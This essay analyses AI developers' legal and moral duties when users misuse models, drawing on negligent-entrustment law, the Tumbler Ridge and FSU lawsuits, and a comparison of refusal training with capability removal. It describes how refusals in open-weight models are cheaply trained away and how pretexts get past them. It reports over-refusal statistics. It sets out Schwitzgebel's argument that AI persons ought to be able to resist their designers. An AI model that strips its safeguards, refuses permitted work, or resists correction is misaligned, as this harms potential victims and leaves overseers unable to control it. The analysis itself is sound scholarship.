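Under the legal doctrine of negligent entrustment, a supplier may have to compensate people injured by someone he knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse what he supplied. The *Restatement of Torts* applies the rule to sellers, lenders and donors. In one of its examples, a father gives his adult son a car, knowing that the son has epilepsy and intends to drive. If the son has a seizure at the wheel and injures someone, the father can be liable.

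In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a woman in Vermont paid for a car for her grandnephew, who then injured someone in a crash. There was evidence that she knew he had no licence and had failed the driving test several times, and that a relative had told her he abused alcohol and drugs. The state's supreme court held that someone who pays for a car can be liable for entrusting it, just as someone who lends a car can. Courts do not make car dealers ask every customer for a licence, but the court thought a jury should consider the claim against this dealer because the woman had told him that her grandnephew had none.

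The doctrine also covers shops. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man bought a rifle after drinking a great deal of whisky and beer, then shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to someone it knows is drunk.

According to a comment in the *Restatement*, people who sell cars and guns to the general public need not screen every buyer just because they can foresee that some will misuse what they buy. Screening would burden many honest customers to find a few dangerous ones, who might lie anyway. A legislature can still decide that the burden is worth it, as the US Congress did when it required licensed gun dealers to run background checks.

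The law treats a seller who suspects a particular customer very differently from one who knows only that some customers are dangerous. The *Restatement* makes a similar distinction for intentional harm. Someone who is practically certain that his act will injure another person generally counts as intending the injury, but a comment recommends limiting this rule to cases where the victim is a particular person or one of a small group in one place. Otherwise, every large manufacturer would count as intending the accidents its products cause.

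### Software and its future users

*When AI Moves Downstream*, a 2023 conference paper by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, applies the idea of knowing one's users to programmers. It uses two models of responsibility. Under the "fixed history" model, a developer has little responsibility for what others later do with its software. An example is the maker of a well-built compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run. Under the "chained history" model, the developer keeps some responsibility for later uses. This model applies, for example, to the makers of a program that matches DNA samples, because it has a special purpose and handles sensitive data.

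The choice between the fixed and chained models depends on five features of the software: how close it is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer controls or knows about its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. Grodzinsky and colleagues think AI's general purpose favours the fixed model, while its risk, its data and the developer's lack of control over users favour the chained one. They conclude that the chained model fits language models better.

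They also hold that open-source developers have more responsibility because they have less control over who uses their software. People with less control usually have less responsibility, but the claim makes sense if the developer chose to give up control. The paper discusses interviews that Widder and colleagues conducted in 2022 with people who worked on an open-source program for making deepfakes. Some of them said that their licence prevented them from controlling how others used the program, but the project had chosen that licence, so the lack of control is not an excuse.

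The scheme gives less guidance about a developer that hosts its model. Grodzinsky and colleagues say that a company that uses prices or enforceable contract terms to limit who gets its software ought to be less responsible for later uses, if there are no clear ethical failures. Such a company is also more likely to discover that a customer is dangerous, and it may then be more responsible than a company that never checked its customers.

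### How a host comes to know its users

A host with 100 million users cannot read every conversation, so it uses software to search for dangerous ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software flags nine of the ten people who are planning an attack and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 0.09% of flagged users will be planning an attack. Reporting them all to the police would do much of the damage that Brown fears from companies that report anyone who asks about guns.

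Now suppose that employees read the flagged conversations, clear 99% of the innocent users and keep all nine attackers on the list. About 109 people remain, each with roughly an 8% chance of being an attacker, which is higher than the chance the programmer gave Martin. Some of them will have written things that make their chance much higher than 8%. The developer has narrowed a crowd of strangers to a short list of accounts, and can close any of them without affecting anyone else.

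Frick thinks that when a plan has several stages, people must be able to justify each choice when they make it. He considers a policy of drawing lots to select people for painful medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone might expect to gain from the policy, because the experiments would lead to cures. But once the draw has picked someone, the doctors would have to justify the experiment to that person, and they could not. Likewise, a developer may be right to offer the tutor to the public and still need a separate justification for continuing to serve a user after its staff have read that he wants to attack a hospital.

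### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. The company has said that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). It has also confirmed that she had a second account that stayed active after the ban.

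Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports 41 suits against OpenAI in a Californian federal court over a school shooting in Canada, brought by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter in particular might be dangerous, not just that some users are violent. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they allege that an automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, and that a safety team recommended sending the conversations to the police. They also claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible.

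OpenAI replies that it judged the case to fall below its threshold for telling the police. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denies that politics or public relations played any part in the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has publicly apologised for not reporting the account. His apology suggests he thinks the company should have acted differently, but it does not establish that the law required the company to do so.

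The company asked the court to dismiss the suits in September and filed further arguments in November. It argues that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also says that average use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

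One plaintiff relied on the duty of psychotherapists under Californian law to protect people from dangerous patients. The duty dates from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. OpenAI answers that the company, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists. That may defeat the legal claim, but it is a weak moral answer, because the danger to the woman did not depend on the psychologist's licence. OpenAI has a better moral argument in that the psychologist could tell who the victim would be, whereas OpenAI says that nothing in the account pointed to the school.

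Negligent entrustment would cover only part of the plaintiffs' complaint. It requires a supplier to stop supplying someone dangerous, and OpenAI did close the first account. Whether it should have recognised her when she came back is a separate question. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI should have warned the police. One might expect the same of a man who lends a friend a gun and takes it back after hearing the friend talk about a massacre. Taking back the gun ends his own contribution, but the friend may find another, and calling the police would take little effort. If OpenAI's employees did judge the threat credible, the company's position was much closer to this man's than to that of a dealer who knows only that some buyers are violent.

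In the main ruling so far, reported in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the judge rejected OpenAI's arguments for keeping the conversations sealed and ordered their release on December 8, 2026, with some passages blacked out. She called ChatGPT's responses to the user a central issue in the cases but did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone or whether it caused the deaths.

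### The Florida State University lawsuits

In the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, one of which Brown criticised, the plaintiffs complain that nobody reviewed the conversations before the shooting. In the Canadian case, by contrast, employees had reviewed the account, and the parties disagree about what the company should have done next.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman on May 10, 2026. She said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI "knew this would happen" and that "it was only a matter of time". This is statistical knowledge, some of which the maker of any very popular tool has. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from ChatGPT's popularity, telling Engadget that it is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes.

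Joshi's complaint goes further than her statement. According to News4JAX (2026), it alleges negligent entrustment as well as negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. To succeed on entrustment, she would presumably have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about this user, not just about users in general. CyberScoop reports that she alleges ChatGPT could recall the man's earlier conversations, and that hundreds of chats together revealed a possible plan aimed at his own university. If that is true, it weakens Brown's point that the man may have asked the troubling questions in separate conversations.

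OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting. In The Straits Times' *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, a spokesman says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage violence, and that the company gave the police the suspect's account after the shooting. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the suspect planned and had no duty to warn, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). Joshi replied in October that free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

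By then other victims had sued too. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss the new versions in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for either shooting.

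OpenAI's claim that it "could not have known" may mean that no person at the company knew, or that no reasonable system would have noticed. Only the second would fully excuse OpenAI, because a company that hosts a model chooses how closely to monitor its use. But as the monitoring example shows, the plaintiffs can't rely on a few alarming questions. They have to show that the conversations as a whole would have stood out from those of thousands of hunters, novelists and worried students.

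### Choosing who gets the strongest tools

A developer can also learn about users before giving them access to a model. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives selected users fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply on behalf of their teams, and researchers who need more permissive models can ask for an invitation. OpenAI explained that a request to find weaknesses in code might come from the code's owner or from an attacker.

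Applicants to such a programme are not a random sample of the public. Suppose that 50,000 people apply and that one in 10,000 is a criminal, a thousand times the rate among the tutor's users. If OpenAI admitted everybody, it would expect to supply five criminals. If its checks stopped nine out of ten of them, it would supply an average of 0.5, with about a 39% chance of supplying at least one. These figures are invented, but they show that selection can greatly reduce the danger without removing it. Kadish's employee knew exactly who the burglar was, so a verified name is not proof of good intentions.

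A developer that selects who can use its model is more like someone who makes a gift or a loan. It decides on each applicant individually, so if an application reveals a conviction for extortion, the developer cannot excuse admitting that person by saying that screening the whole public would be impractical. Selection also lets the developer be more generous. A hospital security team may need the same abilities that an attacker wants, and a single rule for everyone would have to allow both of them to use those abilities or neither.

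The burden of proof falls unevenly, though. It is easier for a bank to prove that it employs a security team than for a teenager to prove that she is teaching herself to find bugs, or for a volunteer to prove that they maintain a free program when the developer cannot check documents from their country. If the programme excludes many such people, their losses should be counted together with those of the clinics that lose staff trained in defending networks.

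### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release can reach millions of strangers, as a product can, so the developer cannot say that misuse is very unlikely, as the programmer can about his friend's daughter. The developer also cannot watch how the model is used or take it back, which is the same difficulty that comes with a gift.

The developer will therefore rarely face the decision OpenAI allegedly faced in June 2025, when it had evidence about one dangerous user. This protects the developer from blame for ignoring such evidence, but it deserves little credit for that, because it has also given up the means of identifying such a user and stopping him. Being unable to tell which users are dangerous is a reason to be more careful about what it releases.

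A developer may still have good reasons to publish the weights. A clinic, for example, can run the tutor without sending patients' details to another company, and legitimate users may vastly outnumber the few people who would misuse it. But the developer has to weigh those reasons once, before it knows anything about its users. Its own safeguards have to be in the weights on the day it publishes them, though other people may provide some protection too.

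## Whether training a model to refuse meets the same duty as removing a capability

Before releasing the weights, a developer can make the tutor safer by training it to refuse requests for ransomware or by keeping it from learning to write ransomware. Either way, a man who wants help attacking the hospital may not get it. But a tutor trained to refuse still has the ability to write ransomware, so it isn't obvious that its developer has done as much for the patients as one whose tutor never learned how.

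### The packed glass

Philosophers have debated a similar question about fragility. On a simple definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird objected to this definition in the 1990s because it gives the wrong answer about a glass in protective packing. The glass would survive a blow, yet it seems as fragile as ever. They say the packing only "masks" its fragility.

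Other philosophers, including Sungho Choi, reply that a glass in its packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. The dispute may seem mostly about words, since both sides expect the same thing to happen with the packing and without it. Likewise, people may disagree about whether to call a refusing tutor dangerous or safe, though they agree that the tutor would help attackers if someone removed its refusals. The hospital's safety depends on how likely someone is to remove them.

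In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn distinguishes a glass from the parcel made up of the glass and its wrapping. The parcel has no disposition to break when dropped, although the glass inside it does. People who use a hosted model are handling the parcel, because the developer's classifiers and monitoring surround the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model without those safeguards, which is like handling the glass without its wrapping.

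Refusal training differs somewhat from packing because it changes the model's weights. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis mentions that glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Annealing resembles capability removal because it alters the glass and leaves nothing to unwrap, whereas refusal training alters the model but leaves the capability in place. A closer parallel is Turyn's description of drunkenness as an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities. A drunk surgeon still knows how to operate and will be able to do it again tomorrow. Turyn also notes that a mask may only make a result less likely or less severe, as thin bubble wrap does for a glass, and this is true of most refusals.

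In philosophers' broad sense of the word, a capability is a disposition. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in separating the dispositions of objects from the abilities of agents. A glass is fragile because of its structure, whereas a dog learns to sit, and a climber to climb, by trying, getting feedback and trying again. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think a program that follows fixed rules has dispositions like those of the glass, but a system trained by reinforcement learning acquires something closer to an ability.

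On this account, the tutor's skill with encryption and its tendency to refuse are both dispositions, and feedback during training may have shaped both. Refusal is therefore not a lesser kind of property than incapacity. It may still be a worse safeguard, because it can be strong without being robust. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call a disposition strong if it nearly always shows itself in the right conditions, and robust if it does so across a wide range of conditions. A dog that always sits when its master tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong disposition to sit but not a robust one. The tutor might refuse 999 out of 1,000 plain requests for ransomware and then help a man who claims to be writing a novel. His story would make no difference if the tutor had never learnt to write ransomware.

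There are four main answers to whether refusal training and capability removal meet the same duty: both are only means of reducing harm, removal takes priority, a model's dispositions matter in their own right, and removal can wrong honest users.

### One duty to reduce expected harm

The simplest answer is that the developer has a duty to reduce foreseeable harm, as far as the burden of doing so is justified, and may use whichever method does this best. It makes no difference to the patients whether an attack fails because the tutor refused to help or because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

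Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tutor without safeguards would lead to $50 million of harm. Refusal training costs $10 million and removal costs $30 million. These costs include losses to honest users, which is why removal is so expensive. If the developer hosts the tutor, refusal training prevents 60% of the harm and removal prevents 90%. If it publishes the weights, removal prevents 80%, but refusal training prevents only 5%, because most attackers can train the refusals away or find someone who has.

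| Release | Safeguard | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Refusal training | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Hosted | Removal | $45 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Open-weight | Refusal training | $2.5 million | $10 million | −$7.5 million |
| Open-weight | Removal | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |

The host should choose refusal training. Removing the capability instead would prevent another $15 million of harm but cost another $20 million, so it would fail Learned Hand's test. Doing both would also fail, because refusal training leaves only $20 million of harm. Even if removal prevented 90% of that, the host would spend $30 million to prevent $18 million of harm.

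A developer that publishes the weights should remove the capability. It cannot defend itself by pointing to the $10 million it spent on refusal training, since the training prevented only $2.5 million of harm. A developer that keeps control of its model has the same duty, but that control changes what the duty requires.

The right method also depends on how much harm is at stake. If the harm without safeguards is H, in millions of dollars, a host gains

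0.6H − 10

from refusal training and

0.9H − 30

from removal. The two are equal when H is about 67. Above that, even a host should remove the capability. A developer might therefore be right to rely on refusals for requests about petty fraud and wrong to rely on them for help with making a virus deadlier, although it hosts the same model in both cases.

On these figures, a hosted tutor with refusal training leaves $20 million of harm and costs $10 million to protect, a total of $30 million. An open-weight tutor with the capability removed leaves $10 million of harm and costs $30 million to protect, a total of $40 million. Open release is therefore the better choice only if it brings more than $10 million of extra benefits, such as letting clinics keep patients' details on their own machines.

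The main difficulty with this answer is that nobody has these figures. Experiments can partly measure what share of the harm refusals prevent once people can alter the weights, but the harm a new model would do without safeguards is largely guesswork. The developer also does most of the guessing. A company that would rather not pay for removal can persuade itself that refusals prevent 60% of the harm when they prevent 30%. At 30%, refusal training nets the host only $5 million and removal is clearly better. A duty to choose whichever option is estimated to be better may be correct and still work badly when the people who make the estimates have to pay for the result.

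### Eliminating a hazard before guarding it

Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, then to replace it with something less dangerous, then to put a guard around it. They rely on warnings, training and protective clothing only for the danger that remains. A paint factory that uses a poisonous solvent should look for a harmless one before it installs better fans, and should install the fans before it hands out masks. With a harmless solvent, no one is poisoned if the fans break down or workers take off their masks.

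Applied to a model, the rule would require a developer to consider removing a capability before training the model to refuse. The developer would first have to ask whether the tutor needs to know how to write ransomware, and could rely on refusals only if it had a good reason to leave the knowledge in. The rule would at least make it harder to justify the cheaper method by adjusting an estimate.

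Siddiqui and colleagues come close to this position when they describe their absolute prohibitions as a backstop for when efforts to align a model fail. They also argue that relying entirely on training after the main run may damage a model's performance more than combining several kinds of control. But they don't rank removal first in every case. If a model works out something harmful by combining harmless facts, they think controls on the surrounding system are the better protection.

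Such a model is a problem for the engineers' rule, because a developer can remove every document about a danger and still need a guard. A more serious problem is that a model's hazard and its product are often the same thing. The factory can switch solvents and still sell paint, but a developer that removes virology to stop people from making viruses deadlier also removes much of what the nurse wanted to learn. Some harmful abilities are so ordinary that nobody would consider removing them. A model that can write a polite and persuasive letter can write one to a fraud victim, and only its dispositions or the system around it could stop it from doing so.

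Engineers also apply their rule only where elimination is practicable, so they would not tell a surgeon to give up scalpels. The rule is most convincing as a presumption in favor of removing a capability, which is stronger when few honest people need it. A developer should have to explain why it left in detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, but not why it left in knowledge of encryption, which every bank and hospital depends on.

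### Models that behave like accomplices

Two tutors could lead to the same number of attacks on hospitals in different ways. One answers ordinary questions about encryption, and a few attackers misuse the answers. The other often answers such questions too poorly to be useful, but when a man tells it he wants to shut down a hospital and doesn't care who dies, it congratulates him and draws up a plan. The expected harm is equal, but most people would think it more wrong to release the second tutor.

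A person who helped the man in this way would be an accomplice. Someone might therefore hold that developers have a separate duty not to release models that behave like accomplices, regardless of the total harm. The developer of such a model both trained it and made it available to the criminal it helped.

Ramakrishnan proposes a legal duty that would fit this idea, although his examples mostly involve models that do wrong themselves. Developers would have to take care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person did them. His examples include an agent that defrauds someone after being told to keep an online business profitable, and a shop's security system that locks in an innocent customer. Victims in such cases would often recover nothing under existing negligence law.

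Ramakrishnan rejects the obvious fix, a general duty not to cause financial loss through carelessness, because he thinks it would cover far too much. He imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the markets. If a stranger buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money, nobody thinks the trader should pay. He would also reject a general duty not to enable fraud by others. If a programmer teaches a young person to code and the pupil then commits fraud online, the programmer should seldom face a lawsuit, though she might deserve one if she had very strong reason to expect fraud from that particular pupil.

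Ramakrishnan gives four reasons for imposing the narrower duty on AI developers:

- **Their promises.** Many developers have told governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating them partly for that reason.
- **Ordinary moral opinion.** Courts have created new duties before when the law fell behind what most people thought was right, as they did for privacy, and he expects most people to agree that developers have a strong moral duty here.
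- **Dependence.** People who reasonably rely on what a model tells them depend on its developer's care and can do little to protect themselves.
- **Authorship.** The developer made the agent, including its disposition to do wrong.

The last reason is the most relevant to refusal. Ramakrishnan supports it with a recent case in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The majority stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was especially likely to commit fraud. Unlike a bank, which only hires its employees, a developer shapes a model's tendencies during training and can test them before anyone else uses the model.

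Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction rule to make such claims easier to prove. A victim normally has to show what the developer did carelessly, which is hard when most experts work or used to work for AI companies, or depend on them for access to models. Under his rule, a victim who showed that the model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the victim but would not have to. A court might count a model's behavior as a malfunction if a person who did the same thing would commit a serious crime or intentional tort, or if it violated users' or others' clear expectations of safety. He thinks either test would cover a model that urges a user to kill himself, or that agrees with a deluded user that his family is plotting to murder him.

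Either test would probably also cover the tutor that planned the attack on the hospital, since a person who did the same would have committed a crime. Neither test would cover the tutor that answered a plain question about encryption. The hospital would have an easier case against the developer of the first tutor, even if both tutors contributed to equally damaging attacks.

Ramakrishnan's own work also contains the best objection to judging a developer by its model's conduct. He rejects the idea that developers should answer for their models' carelessness as employers answer for their employees'. Suppose a woman persuades a model that she needs instructions for a chemical weapon in order to defend people against it. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, but the developer can still be at fault if it had no monitoring that would have detected what she was doing.

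Judging only the model's behavior could make people less safe. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that can either train its model to refuse requests that seem malicious, or check users' identities and let the model answer approved users freely. If the developer had to pay damages whenever the model acted unreasonably, it would have some reason to choose refusals, even if checking identities prevented more misuse. He concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might behave dangerously, not whether the model behaved reasonably.

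This also suggests that the eager tutor seems worse because its behavior is evidence about the people who trained it, even if a model can't be guilty of anything. A developer that tested the tutor must have seen it congratulate people who said they wanted to kill patients, and must have cared very little to release it anyway. A developer that never tested for something so basic is hardly better.

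A duty about a model's dispositions would still differ in practice from a duty to reduce harm. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a tutor that reliably refuses to help with ransomware, and an attacker retrains his copy until it helps him attack a hospital. The attacker created the disposition to help, so the developer did not release a model disposed to help attackers. But the developer supplied the capability and could have expected someone to retrain the model, so it may have done far too little to protect the hospital. Now suppose another developer removes everything about ransomware from its tutor, but the tutor still tries to help attackers and produces code that doesn't run. That tutor harms no hospital, but its developer should worry that it might help with a crime it has the knowledge to assist.

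### What removal costs honest users

A model trained to refuse can still give different answers depending on who is asking and why. For example, a nurse on an infectious disease ward might ask an AI tutor which mutations make a virus more dangerous to her patients. A tutor that refuses strangers could still tell her, perhaps after checking where she works, but one that never learnt the answer couldn't, whatever she proved about herself.

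Siddiqui and colleagues regard this sensitivity to context mainly as a weakness, because attackers invent contexts. They are right about attackers, but the same sensitivity also lets a developer treat the nurse fairly. If a developer removes a capability it could have safely offered to people like her, she loses that capability for the sake of protection that was possible without the loss.

It is less clear whether this wrongs her or is merely unfortunate. Nobody owes her an AI tutor, just as a library does not wrong its readers when it declines to buy a book. She would have a stronger complaint if the developer had sold her hospital a tutor for infectious diseases and then removed the dangerous parts of the subject without saying so. The same would be true if the tutor gave wrong answers where the gaps were, because after a refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere. If neither happened,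 her loss seems to be one of the costs of removal already included in the $30 million figure.

A further objection is that refusals often ignore context in practice. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study by the philosophers Cameron Pattison and Seth Lazar and a colleague, examined requests for help evading rules that do not deserve obedience. The researchers wrote queries like those people post on internet forums, in which a rule was unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to impose it, or plainly called for an exception. The cases ranged from silly rules in church groups to persecution by a state. For comparison, the researchers added requests to evade good rules. According to their Philosophy of Computing summary, also titled *Blind Refusal*, they put 1,290 queries to 18 models and collected more than 23,000 responses.

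The models gave usable advice in 24.6% of the 19,430 cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. In the rest, they refused or offered sympathy, general information or advice to go through official channels. They helped in 4.2% of the cases with good rules, so the quality of the rule affected their answers, but not much. They helped most often against authorities with no standing, in 32.9% of cases.

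The models still refused 59.6% of requests when the researchers counted only those that posed no independent danger. This excluded requests that might be dangerous for other reasons, such as a question about avoiding police surveillance, because that danger could explain a refusal. Philosophy of Computing reports that Claude and Gemini often considered whether the request was legitimate and whether the person seemed trustworthy. Grok helped far more often than the others, but it was also an outlier in helping people evade good rules.

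These results concern rule-breaking, not pathogens or ransomware, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of which rules deserve to be obeyed. The study also counts a model as not having helped when it points a whistleblower to a lawyer, although some whistleblowers would be grateful for the advice. But the study weakens the claim that refusal is kinder to honest users than removing the capability. Refusal can take their reasons into account, but a developer gives up most of that advantage by training a model to refuse whenever a request looks suspicious.

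Poor refusals are easier to repair than missing knowledge, though. If a host discovers that its tutor refuses to help nurses, it can soon train the tutor to recognise them, but if it filtered virology out of the training data, it has to teach the tutor the subject.

### A teacher who omits a lesson and one who forms a character

Teachers use both methods. A chemistry teacher may leave out the lesson on explosives, or may teach it and try to shape pupils' characters so that they would never use it to hurt anyone. Few people would think the two teachers had done the same job, even if none of their pupils ever built a bomb.

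Removing a capability works well against a misuse the developer has foreseen, but the developer of a general-purpose model can remove only the capabilities it knows about. A well-trained tendency to refuse might also extend to a crime that nobody had thought of at the time of release. Similarly, a teacher who leaves explosives out of the lessons does nothing to stop a cruel pupil from poisoning a neighbour's dog, while good character in the pupil helps with dangers the teacher never imagined.

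A model whose main danger is that it will help someone else commit a crime is like an apprentice locksmith. The master can leave out the lesson on safes, or teach it and train the apprentice to turn burglars away. Most masters would teach it, because an apprentice who knows about safes is more useful to honest people who have lost their keys. They might decide differently if burglars could copy the apprentice and work on the copies for as long as they liked until one agreed to help. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in that position, so however well it has trained the model to refuse, it has to consider what the model could do if someone undid that training.

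How a teacher forms character also matters. Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe Ryle's distinction between drill, which produces the same response every time, and training, which develops a pupil's own judgement. A drilled apprentice might refuse to open any safe for anyone with a scar, while a trained one would ask whose safe it was. Many of the refusals in *Blind Refusal* look more like drill.

Parents and teachers are not usually responsible for everything a grown pupil does, because the pupil has had other influences and made his own choices. A developer has a weaker excuse, because it chose almost everything its model learnt from and can test the model thousands of times before release. If the model helps the first person who asks it for help attacking a hospital, the developer can't blame outside influences.

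### Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic's method for Claude Fable 5 is partly like refusal and partly like removal. Classifiers send risky requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, risky biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is generally capable but has less knowledge of biology and cannot help a malicious user as much.

Anthropic also warns users to expect a fallback for a large share of questions in areas like virology, and for requests to build malware or tools for attacking computers. Fable 5 can help with routine security work, though many of those requests are likely to fall back too. The company says the safeguards are meant to block the level of ability found in Mythos, the version of the model it offers to vetted defenders.

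This arrangement resembles a thought experiment in which philosophers imagine a live electrical wire connected to a device that makes the wire dead whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live the rest of the time, but nobody can get a shock from it. Fable 5's knowledge of biology is likewise available until someone asks for the dangerous part. To the user, the extra capability might as well not exist, but it remains complete in the weights, so a thief who copied them would have all of it.

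A fallback harms honest users less than a refusal does. Suppose a wrongly refused question deprives a nurse of $5 worth of help, while a slightly worse answer deprives her of $1 worth. For the same total loss to honest users, the developer can then set its classifiers to wrongly flag five times as many harmless questions, and so catch more of the attackers. Anthropic accepts that the arrangement has drawbacks, but judged them acceptable because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

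The method protects people only from harm that the stronger model can enable and the weaker one cannot. If Opus 5 can already explain something harmful, an attacker can ask it directly. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, biology questions put to Opus 5 do not fall back to another model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Flagged cybersecurity questions fall back to the older Opus 4.8. The method's safety therefore depends on whether Anthropic has judged the weaker models correctly and keeps the weights private.

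### Dispositions and the possibility of AI persons

If some future model could itself be wronged, its developer would have a new reason to treat dispositions differently from capabilities. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara's makers designed her to care most about the girl she serves, and she would gladly die to make the girl's life slightly better. She is content, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to build her, because her makers left her unable to see that she matters as much as the girl does.

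He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals.

1. An AI that is safe and aligned is unable to turn against the values its designers gave it or to resist people who oppress it.
2. An AI that matters morally as much as a human being ought to be able to do both.
3. Therefore, nobody should make an AI of that kind safe and aligned.

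The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building AI servants by comparing them to people who are happy in humble jobs. Petersen argues that if a man may choose to wash dishes because he likes it, a robot may too. Schwitzgebel answers that the man still serves his own interests and will leave if the job becomes unbearable. A robot that could do the same would be our equal, but it would not be safe in Schwitzgebel's sense, since it would sometimes put itself first.

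Schwitzgebel's conclusion applies only to systems with moral standing like a human's. He does not object to safe and aligned systems that lack it, and suggests that developers who want such systems should avoid giving them the features that moral standing depends on. He doubts that anyone will settle what those features are in the next twenty years, so he advises against designing systems to be safe and aligned unless we know that they lack them. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as if a safe and aligned AI were the only way to save humanity. He also admits that his argument will probably not persuade classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, since a world full of happy servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

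Even if the tutor were a person, the argument would not apply to every kind of refusal training. A self-respecting person would also refuse to help lock a hospital out of its records, and good parents teach their children not to help with crimes. Schwitzgebel objects to training that makes an AI give way to people whenever its interests conflict with theirs. Removing a capability could also be wrong. Leaving pathogens out of a person's education seems harmless, but a developer that removed an AI's ability to question its orders would make it as deferential as Klara.

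The objection gives a developer that is unsure of its model's status some reason to limit the model's knowledge in narrow areas rather than train it to be obedient in general. But the objection is a weak reason not to teach the tutor to turn away people who want to kill patients, because a tutor that respected itself and others would turn them away anyway.

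## How well refusals and missing capabilities last in open-weight models

The comparison between refusal training and removal used invented figures, assuming that once the tutor's weights were public, refusals would prevent 5% of the harm and removal would prevent 80%. No experiment has measured those percentages, but related experiments have measured how much further training a safeguard withstands before the model regains the behavior or capability its developer tried to remove.

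### Refusals

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes little expertise or money, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel explain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* An attacker may not need to do it at all, because Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests.

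*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, repeats a common explanation for this weakness, which is that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has. The tutor's refusals may put off an impulsive user who downloads the official version and gives up, but they offer the hospital very little protection from anyone more determined.

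### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. The developer chooses some texts for the model to forget and others for it to retain. A widely used method called RMU then adjusts the weights so that the first group produces random signals inside the model, while the second produces nearly the same signals as before. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the signals for unwanted texts away from their original pattern. If either method works, the model has nothing useful to draw on when someone asks about a dangerous pathogen, but it can still explain immunology.

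In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model to recover the missing knowledge, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacker makes little progress. This takes a lot of computing power and, like other adversarial training, tends to be weaker against attacks the developer did not try.

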